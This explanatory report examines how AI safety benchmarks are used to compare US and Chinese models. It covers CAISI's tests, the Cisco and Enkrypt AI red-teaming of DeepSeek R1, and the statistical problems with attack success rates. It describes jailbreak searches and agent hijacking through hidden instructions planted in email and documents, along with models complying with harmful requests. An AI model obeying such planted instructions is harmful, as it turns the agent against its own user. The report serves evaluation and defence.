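# AI safety benchmarks in the rivalry between the United States and China

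## What do safety benchmarks measure, and how does a score become a claim about a country?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, with a scoring rule, that measures whether an AI model behaves dangerously or can be made to. Researchers built the early ones to compare models or defences. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and security researchers soon published poor scores for it. Since then, people in Washington and the press have also used benchmarks to compare countries. In a national comparison, someone compares models and states the result as a fact about countries, such as "Chinese AI is less safe". Such claims now appear in headlines and congressional reports, often alongside proposals for bans or for selling China fewer chips.

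Two government bodies do much of the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing unit, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Its duties include assessing "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The unit took the name in that title after a September 2026 executive order made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI, but most of its evaluations carry the old name. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sometimes tests models jointly with CAISI.

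Three Chinese developers make most of the models in dispute. DeepSeek is an AI laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI.

Export controls are US rules restricting the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The chip rules of October 2022 limited processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data, and the government tightened them a year later because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just inside the limits, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

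### Four things called "safety"

Refusal is the simplest of them to test. The evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it answers. The result depends heavily on the list. *HarmBench* (2024), which many later comparisons draw on, has 510 distinct harmful behaviours, while the older AdvBench has 520 entries but, by the *HarmBench* count, only 58 distinct behaviours. CAISI uses a private list of 30 requests about hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that each request has an openly malicious purpose because much legitimate security work would otherwise look the same. CAISI's biology test scores whether the model complied and in how much detail, not whether the answer was right, so a model that confidently writes nonsense can score as badly as one that knows the subject.

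Separately, benchmarks measure resistance to two kinds of attack, which have different victims. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The user is the attacker, and the harm falls on somebody else. In agent hijacking, an attacker harms the user by hiding instructions in material an AI agent reads, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. In CAISI's hijacking benchmark, the model works as an office assistant with simulated email, calendar and documents. CAISI plants hostile instructions in these and counts how often the agent carries them out. A company choosing a model to handle its email should care a lot about that result and rather less about jailbreaks.

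Dangerous-capability tests instead measure how much a model could help an attacker if it tried, so a high score is worrying. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5, making the US models more dangerous by this measure. Developers tend to present the same kind of result as an achievement. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported this as news about the race between the two countries.

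Narrative tests measure how often a model repeats or censors material in line with a government's position. CAISI asks politically sensitive questions and reports the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers align with. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the figure was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official guidance embedded in them. It is debatable whether such tests belong under "safety". A slanted answer is a defect for a reader who relies on it, but it doesn't help anyone hack a computer system, so an average that mixed narrative scores with hacking scores would mean very little.

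A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is the clearest example. CAISI tried to hijack it with the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks and never succeeded. The model also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set it in building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

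In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other two DeepSeek models evaluated. But three months later, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

### The attack success rate

Most published figures for resistance to attack are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempted requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. A lower rate is safer. Suppose a tester applies a jailbreak to 50 harmful requests and gets 12 harmful answers. The rate is 12/50, or 24%. Luck matters a good deal with so few requests, so a 95% confidence interval around that 24% runs from about 14% to 37%.

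The fraction depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Testers often count a request as a success if any one of several attempts gets through. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts on the same model.

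A score also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. An answer can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only checked that such phrases were absent, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were.

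### Open weights and two levels of safeguards

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all release models this way. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. However, the American company OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss.

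Safeguards exist at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the model, so they are included in the weights. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a provider runs around the model, such as a separate program that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. They are absent when someone else hosts the weights. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and also built systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the training but not those systems.

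Anyone who has a model's weights can change them to remove even its safety training. CAISI attacked open-weight models only through prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

A score can change considerably depending on which safeguards are running and on whose servers. For capability tests, CAISI disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to see their full ability. The 28.5-step result in the network attack therefore comes from American models in a configuration the public does not get. CAISI left the American safeguards on in its refusal and hijacking tests of GLM-5.2.

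### From a score to a policy

When the Commerce Department published the DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". NIST quotes the secretary's conclusion: "It shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. To get from there to a policy, one has to accept a series of claims:

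1. This model failed this test.
2. This developer is careless.
3. This country's AI is unsafe.
4. The United States should therefore restrict it or outpace it.

Each of these could be true. But each needs evidence that the one above it does not supply.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates a descriptive statement (these attacks succeeded more often on model A than on model B) from an evaluative claim (model B is safer). To make the evaluative claim, a tester has to define what counts as harm, count attempts the same way for both models, and check the judge's errors on each model separately. Using the same judge for both is not enough, because its error rates can differ between models. On average, the reported rate equals the share of answers that are harmful times the share of those the judge catches, plus the share that are harmless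 times the share of those it wrongly flags. In one of the paper's examples, two models each give in to half of all attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model.

Something similar happens with real models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same answers from two of Meta's Llama models. One judge rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3, though that gap could be chance. Another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2. A human annotator found little difference between them.

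Effects of this size are unlikely to erase a gap like the one NIST reported in its jailbreak tests, where DeepSeek's most resistant model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the US models used for comparison complied with 8%. But they could easily reorder models that score close together, and benchmark authors seldom check for this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where benchmark authors defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness".

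A benchmark score alone cannot show that a developer was careless, because that depends on what the developer tested before release, what it found, and whether it fixed anything. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards or agent security, which is some evidence of carelessness, although a company can test without publishing. Two months later Z.ai described several layers of protection for GLM-5.3, so a judgement of the company based only on GLM-5.2, the June model, would soon have been out of date. A low refusal rate may also reflect a deliberate choice. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced cyber-defence tools, and a company with that view might accept fewer refusals on exploit-building. Someone could still consider that choice reckless, but the dispute would then be about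 which requests a model should refuse, which a low refusal rate cannot settle.

A claim about a country's models needs a sample of that country's developers, chosen by some rule other than who is in the news. After the DeepSeek evaluation, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert". Less than a year later, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 withstood the public hijacking attacks, though the closed US models still held out longer against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model. Think tanks generalise in the same way. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?*, on the foreign-policy advice that models give, describes DeepSeek-V3 as sharing an escalatory tendency with "other Chinese" models, but the initial study of seven models included only one Chinese model, Qwen2 72B.

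Comparing countries also requires choosing a model to represent each one. CAISI has a workable rule for capability, which is to track the most capable model released so far by any developer in each country. On that basis, CAISI put the US lead at roughly eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. The equivalent rule for safety is much less obvious. The best-defended model seems the wrong choice, because an attacker will pick the worst-defended model that is still capable enough. An average wouldn't show how well either of these models is defended.

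A test result for one Chinese model is more likely to hold for others if they share its cause, and narrative tests have the best candidate for such a cause. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, states that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to align its answers with party propaganda. If that is right, other Chinese developers presumably face the same pressure. A law seems less likely to explain why a model obeys instructions hidden in an email.

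*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cautions against taking benchmark results alone as assurance for policy decisions. The other evidence needed depends on the policy. A ban on a Chinese model in government offices calls for evidence that officials would use it for the sort of work the tests simulate, and that the permitted alternatives do better. Hijacking scores are relevant to such a ban but have little bearing on chip export controls, where the question is whether fewer chips would make Chinese models less dangerous, or whether a longer American lead would make anyone safer. Dangerous-capability scores are more relevant to export controls because the controls are supposed to hold back capability, though CSIS expects them at best to slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

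Some of the case for restriction does not depend on benchmarks. Besides propaganda, the House Select Committee on the CCP accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, using American chips, and unlawful distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Safety benchmarks measure none of those three, and a ban could be based on the alleged data transfers alone, whatever DeepSeek scored.

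## How were American and Chinese models compared before 2025?

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese researchers published safety rankings that included both Chinese and American models. Politicians and executives in Washington were already warning about a Chinese lead in AI, but the comparisons they gave Congress were mostly of spending and numbers of models. The models ranked in those years are long obsolete, and their scores are now only of historical interest.

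### Two Chinese safety rankings

*SC-Safety* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 models in Chinese on 4,912 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. The "traditional safety" questions cover crime, injury, privacy and ordinary morality, the "responsible AI" questions cover obedience to the law and "social harmony", and the "instruction attacks" try to trick the model. To make the test hard, the researchers tried questions on an existing model and rewrote those it answered safely, until it gave an unsafe answer or they gave up on the question.

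An answer earned 0 if it was risky, 1 if it was safe but uninformative, and 2 if it was safe and useful. A flat refusal therefore got half marks, whereas in CAISI's tests of malicious requests a refusal is simply the right answer. Some of the results, converted to a scale of 100:

| Developer | Model | Overall | Traditional safety | Responsible AI | Instruction attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
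| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| iFlytek | Spark 4.0 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo | 83.8 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 80.7 |
| Baidu | Wenxin | 81.2 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 79.4 |
| Zhipu | ChatGLM2-pro | 79.8 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |
| Meta | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 77.5 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| MiniMax | abab-5.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 79.8 | 63.8 |

Of the ten models from Chinese developers that Xu and colleagues tested, only iFlytek's scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo, by 1.2 points. Baidu's scored 2.6 points lower, and the other eight scored between 4 and 12 points lower. The paper's conclusion that Chinese models were about as safe as GPT-3.5-turbo is therefore generous. iFlytek's small lead is also doubtful, because an automated judge did the scoring. When the researchers compared its scores for one model's answers with the majority vote of three people, the two were at opposite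 ends of the scale 15% of the time.

The result also depended on which American model the Chinese models were compared with. In the same test, the ten Chinese models averaged about nine points less than GPT-4. But several of the ten were small open-weight models, which are more fairly compared with Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat. Models of similar or smaller size from Zhipu, Baichuan and Alibaba all scored one or two points higher than Llama, though the test was in Chinese, which presumably favoured them.

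A month earlier, a team led from Tsinghua University had published *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), a test in Chinese and English. The team gave 25 models up to 11,435 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 came first, with 89.2% correct in Chinese and 88.9% in English. GPT-3.5-turbo got 80.4% and 78.8%. The best scores by Chinese models were 78.5% in Chinese and 77.1% in English, from two different models.

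Many of these questions test knowledge more than behaviour. Some come from middle-school exam papers, and one asks how to stop food drying out in a microwave. The multiple-choice format also exaggerated how much the models differed in use. When the team rewrote 70 difficult questions as ordinary open-ended requests and gave them to six models, the gap between GPT-4 and the weakest of the six shrank from 56 percentage points to 16, although the ranking stayed much the same.

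The source of the questions also affected the rankings. ChatGPT had drafted about 3,500 of them, which people then checked. On ChatGPT's questions about illegal activities, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 89.7% and beat the three Chinese models in that comparison. On questions from other sources in the same category, it scored 78.5% and lost to all three. The same reversal happened in mental health, though not in privacy. Zhang and colleagues regard the bias as limited because it had little effect on other models. That is a fair defence of the benchmark, but it leaves unclear whether GPT-3.5-turbo was safer than its Chinese competitors.

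The researchers left out politics, dropping a category called "Sensitive Topics" because the right answers might differ between Chinese and English contexts. Filters on the Chinese companies' online services rejected so many of the original questions that the researchers had to make a reduced set of 2,100 without highly sensitive keywords. On this set, Zhipu's ChatGLM2 scored 86.8% and GPT-4 scored 89.7%. It is hard to see favouritism in a ranking that GPT-4 led, although Tsinghua researchers had founded Zhipu. iFlytek's chatbot got no overall score because its filter still blocked the questions on bias and illegal activities. A month later, an iFlytek model ranked second in SC-Safety.

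Chinese researchers went on building such tests. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) combined 1,567 multiple-choice questions with 563 risky ones that a model ought to refuse.

### Exams with political content

Chinese developers also reported scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two tests of general knowledge. C-Eval has nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines, according to *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024). Neither test produces a safety score, but both have political content, which the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, has examined. C-Eval includes "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject. The correct answer to one question in the tests, about the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy, is authorisation by the central government. DeepSeek's tests for its December 2024 model included a logic puzzle from an old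 mock civil-service exam that requires the model to refute an argument for Taiwanese independence.

The China Media Project takes this as a sign of the biases that developers want in their models. That may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A model can identify Beijing's position on a test without taking that position in conversation, and ChatGPT scored higher on the Party-ideology sections of C-Eval than a model from Tsinghua and Zhipu. Later American narrative tests score models' written responses rather than their multiple-choice answers.

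### What China required developers to test

China also required safety testing, but to approve products rather than compare them. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services call for a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as the standard for that assessment. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued TC260-003 in February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek and Zhipu were among the companies that helped draft it.

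TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks. Companies must write their own banks of test questions and meet these thresholds:

- On at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering all 31 risks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of them. The company has to check this by hand, by keyword and with a classifier.
- On at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
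- On at least 300 questions that it should answer, it must refuse no more than 5%.

There are limits for training data too. In a manual check of at least 4,000 samples, 96% must be free of the listed risks.

Since each company writes its own questions and may grade itself, one company's 92% can't be compared with another's. The standard doesn't call for a comparison with foreign models.

The first group of risks, violations of "socialist core values", starts with inciting people to subvert state power. It also includes harming the image of the state, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights (including privacy), and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. American developers would consider most of these problems too.

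The Chinese standard gives far less attention to help with weapons or hacking. TC260 tells providers to watch for long-term risks such as AI that deceives humans or copies itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But none of these is among the 31 listed risks, so the standard sets no minimum number of questions on them. They are among the main risks CAISI tests for. The two governments can even mark the same answer in opposite ways. For example, an answer that follows Beijing's line on Taiwan is safe by the Chinese standard but counts against the model in CAISI's narrative test. Some of the confusion comes from the Chinese word *ānquán*, which means both "safety" and "security". The drafters used "security" in their own English title, while the American translators chose "safety".

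A company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions, because the questions that a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The 90% threshold seems to apply to the model's raw output, before any filter, since TC260 defines "model-generated content" that way. If so, developers have a reason to train the required politics into the weights, where it remains when someone abroad downloads the model. The standard covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. A later national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

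### The case against a pause

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems* reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, replied that the United States should not stop unless China showed evidence of stopping too.

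The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023) records an exchange on 19 April 2023 in which Senator Rounds asked three witnesses about a six-month pause in AI development. Rounds thought a pause was the greater risk because "near-peer competitors" would leap ahead, and said they seemed less concerned about the ethics of the technology. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, asked what a six-month pause would achieve apart from losing an advantage. He also warned that China wanted its models to "display socialist characteristics", which would be a serious problem if Chinese AI became the world's standard. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, said a pause would give up American leadership on ethics and norms.

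Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, agreed that a pause would be close to impossible to verify, but disagreed about what leading required. He wanted licensing for powerful models and thought that being first with guardrails would help win over allies. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed time to stop competitors stealing their models. Little of this appeared in the opening of the Fox News report on the hearing, which was about the power a halt would give China.

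Nobody in the exchange about a pause cited a safety score for a model from either country. SC-Safety and SafetyBench did not exist yet, but they probably would not have changed much. The argument against a pause depends on three claims, which are that China would carry on, that it would gain enough ground to matter, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Safety scores are somewhat relevant to the third claim but barely relevant to the first two. Even on the third, the witnesses were more worried about what the Chinese government would do with AI than about how often a Chinese model would answer a dangerous question.

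The comparisons at a House hearing on 18 July 2023 were about money and data. The transcript is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a subcommittee that failing to win on AI risked ceding global influence, and even democracy, to adversaries like China. As evidence, he said China would spend about three times as much on AI as the US government that year and had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020. When a congressman pointed out that the spending comparison left out private investment, Wang agreed that the American total was "incredible" and cited military spending instead.

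Wang did not cite a safety score to support the comparison either. Testing was proposed for the Pentagon's own systems, to make sure they followed its ethical principles. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that the Chinese Communist Party would probably use AI to perfect a surveillance state and export it, a prediction about a government that no benchmark could test.

### Llama and the Chinese military

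In the autumn of 2024, the worry was about Chinese use of an American model. On 1 November, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article, reported that six Chinese researchers had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama to make ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had described the work in a paper that June. They hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning and command decisions, but did not say whether it was in service.

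The reports said ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) identifies the rival as Vicuna-13B, another small model made from Llama, and the 90% was a claim about Vicuna. ChatBIT beat it on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. Neither measures safety or usefulness in a war. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, doubted that it amounted to much, since its makers had added only 100,000 military dialogues.

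Neither report cited a safety score. A Llama model of the same size had come tenth of 13 in SC-Safety, but that score would have been of little use, because anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the Chinese army's use unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that there was no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". Cheung wanted stronger oversight of open models.

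On 4 November, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence ruled out military applications, apparently for Americans too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the company's case in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), which didn't mention ChatBIT. He expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and argued that democracies should want American models to prevail over Chinese ones. He promised "high standards of openness, transparency and accountability" but cited no safety score for Llama or any Chinese model.

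## What did the first safety tests of DeepSeek R1 find, and how were they reported?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and about 12 million people downloaded its chatbot in two days, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. A week later, on the day the release upset the stock market, KELA, a company that tracks cybercrime, announced that R1 was "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT and had given its researchers help with ransomware and explosives. Fortune (2025) reported this alongside a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. DeepSeek's chatbot failed that test 83% of the time and came tenth of 11, but the test measured how chatbots handle the news, which has little to do with whether they help people make explosives.

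On Friday 31 January, the networking company Cisco and a start-up called Enkrypt AI each published a test that compared R1 with American models.

### The Cisco test

Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, ran the test with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. According to Cisco, they drew 50 requests at random from the 400 text requests in HarmBench. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak, and the attack counted as a success if it found one that worked. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. To make the results easier to reproduce, the researchers set every model's "temperature" to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer instead of varying at random.

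The intervals in this table are calculated from Cisco's scores, since Cisco gave none:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
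| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

Press reports give different attack success rates for Claude. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26%, the same as o1-preview, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36%. The 36% figure is right. In ITPro's own breakdown, attacks on Claude succeeded 87.5% of the time on cybercrime and about 26% on average in the other categories, so the overall rate must be higher than 26%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* also puts every model except R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%.

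Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", which had shown at least partial resistance. Llama, however, resisted only two of 50 requests, too few to show that it was more resistant than R1. If the two models were equally weak and the two failed attacks could have fallen anywhere among the 100, both would have fallen on the same model about half the time. A gap this big would therefore appear by chance about half the time (Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.5). If the researchers used the same 50 requests for both models, a test that pairs the answers also gives 0.5.

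GPT-4o resisted seven attacks, which is better evidence of a real difference from R1 (p ≈ 0.01), though the evidence is weaker after accounting for the five American models in the comparison. The o1-preview model resisted 37, and its difference from R1 is beyond reasonable doubt.

R1 therefore did very badly, and much worse than the best American models. But it is hard to draw conclusions about countries from this table, because the best and worst American models were 70 percentage points apart, while R1 was four points from the worst American model.

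### Enkrypt AI's ratios

Enkrypt AI tested R1 with attacks in five areas and compared it with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives most results as ratios. For example, 45% of attacks meant to produce harmful content, such as help with planning a crime, succeeded against R1, 11 times the rate for o1.

| Test | R1's rate | Compared with o1 | Compared with Claude 3 Opus | Compared with GPT-4o |
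|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 11 times | 6 times | 2.5 times |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| "CBRN" content | 13% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 2.5 times | Claude's rate was almost zero | 4.5 times |
| Bias | 83% | similar | 3 times | similar |

The press release, Enkrypt AI (2025), compares R1 with different models in different categories: o1 for harmful content and insecure code, GPT-4o for toxic language, and Claude-3 Opus for bias. Each time, it reports the largest ratio in the table for that category, sometimes rounded down. The line "3x more biased than Claude-3 Opus", for example, leaves out that R1 was about as biased as both OpenAI models.

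The ratios also don't show how badly some American models did. If R1 wrote insecure code in 78% of attacks, 1.25 times GPT-4o's rate, then GPT-4o did so in roughly 62%.

Some of the report's wording changed in the press release. The press release spells out "CBRN" in the usual way, as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the report describes the test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so the 13% is not evidence about nuclear weapons. "Insecure code" in the report became "functional hacking tools" in the press release, although the report does not describe any check that the code worked.

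The publicity also introduced the rivalry with China. The report's findings are about one model and do not mention the Chinese government or a race. The version for news outlets, Enkrypt AI's *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025), opens with the fall in share prices and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's description of R1 as "AI's Sputnik moment". The Manila Times carried this version as a newswire item. In February the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, republished much of the text under the title *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (Enkrypt AI, 2025).

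### Anthropic's bioweapons test

In early February Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a more alarming result in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the ChinaTalk newsletter. Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He went straight on: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way". He thought they might be later that year or the next, and urged DeepSeek to take the risk seriously. (He also argued for export controls in the interview.)

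Amodei did not give the model's version, the number of questions or any other model's score. It is also unclear whether the test measured DeepSeek's ability to produce hard-to-find information or its tendency to refuse such requests, which is what "no blocks" refers to.

In a submission to the White House in March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weapons, even openly malicious ones, which is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks". The company added that R1 had no capabilities directly relevant to national security.

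In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the CCP that careful testing and controls could reduce the risk of misuse, and that "the same is not true for Chinese models". As evidence, he cited Anthropic's study of systems from "companies like DeepSeek" (Clark, 2025). DeepSeek was the only one he named, so his claim about Chinese models in general went well beyond the evidence he cited.

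The first numbers came in September, in written answers to the committee, and were for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark reported that Anthropic had asked the model 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists had rated "concerning". It refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Even with so few questions, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.01 and 0.03).

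Representative Haley Stevens had suggested to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but on these figures they refused about half. Clark did not say how many of the 24 a well-behaved model should refuse, or whether the answers would have helped an attacker. He did restate Amodei's caveat, writing that DeepSeek's R1 models could not create "materially new national security risks".

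In *How to think about DeepSeek*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer quoted the line about having no blocks but left out the caveat about today's models. It also reported Cisco's 100% figure without giving any other model's score.

### What the headlines left out

Cisco's published chart included Llama's 96%, and a reader commented under the post that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better". Only some articles about the test reported this comparison.

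Five of nine news articles about the test gave Llama's figure, but none did so in the headline. They appeared in ITPro, Techzine, Gizmodo (*DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*), TechRadar (*DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*) and Futurism (*DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*). Victor Tangermann, who wrote the Futurism article, gave the figure only near the end. In a sixth article, CX Today acknowledged, without giving figures, that R1 had not done much worse than Llama and GPT-4o.

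The other three articles gave less context. SecurityWeek gave a range of 36% to 96% but did not name the model that scored 96%. Capacity Media's text compared R1 only with o1 and Claude, the two models that had done best. Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) compared it only with o1-preview. A reader who saw R1's 100% next to o1-preview's 26% would have concluded that the Chinese model was nearly four times as easy to attack as the American one, but the same score would hardly have seemed newsworthy next to Llama's 96%. Nine articles, mostly from the technology press, can't show how the press as a whole covered the test, but they do show how much R1's apparent safety depended on which models it was compared with.

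Some reports also made plain mistakes. TechRadar attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* listed Microsoft among the companies compared, apparently in place of Meta. Wccftech wrongly credited a set of 50 tests to another security firm, Adversa AI.

Headlines about Enkrypt AI's ratios similarly left out which models DeepSeek R1 was compared with. TechRadar called DeepSeek 11 times more dangerous than "other AI chatbots" in its headline, but that ratio applied only to o1, and the ratio for GPT-4o was 2.5. Computer Weekly's headline, *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*, was nearly as broad, but the article named the model for each ratio.

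### A company, a training method or a country?

Cisco's explanation was that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it listed were reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), having the model check its own reasoning, and distillation. ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence for Cisco's explanation.

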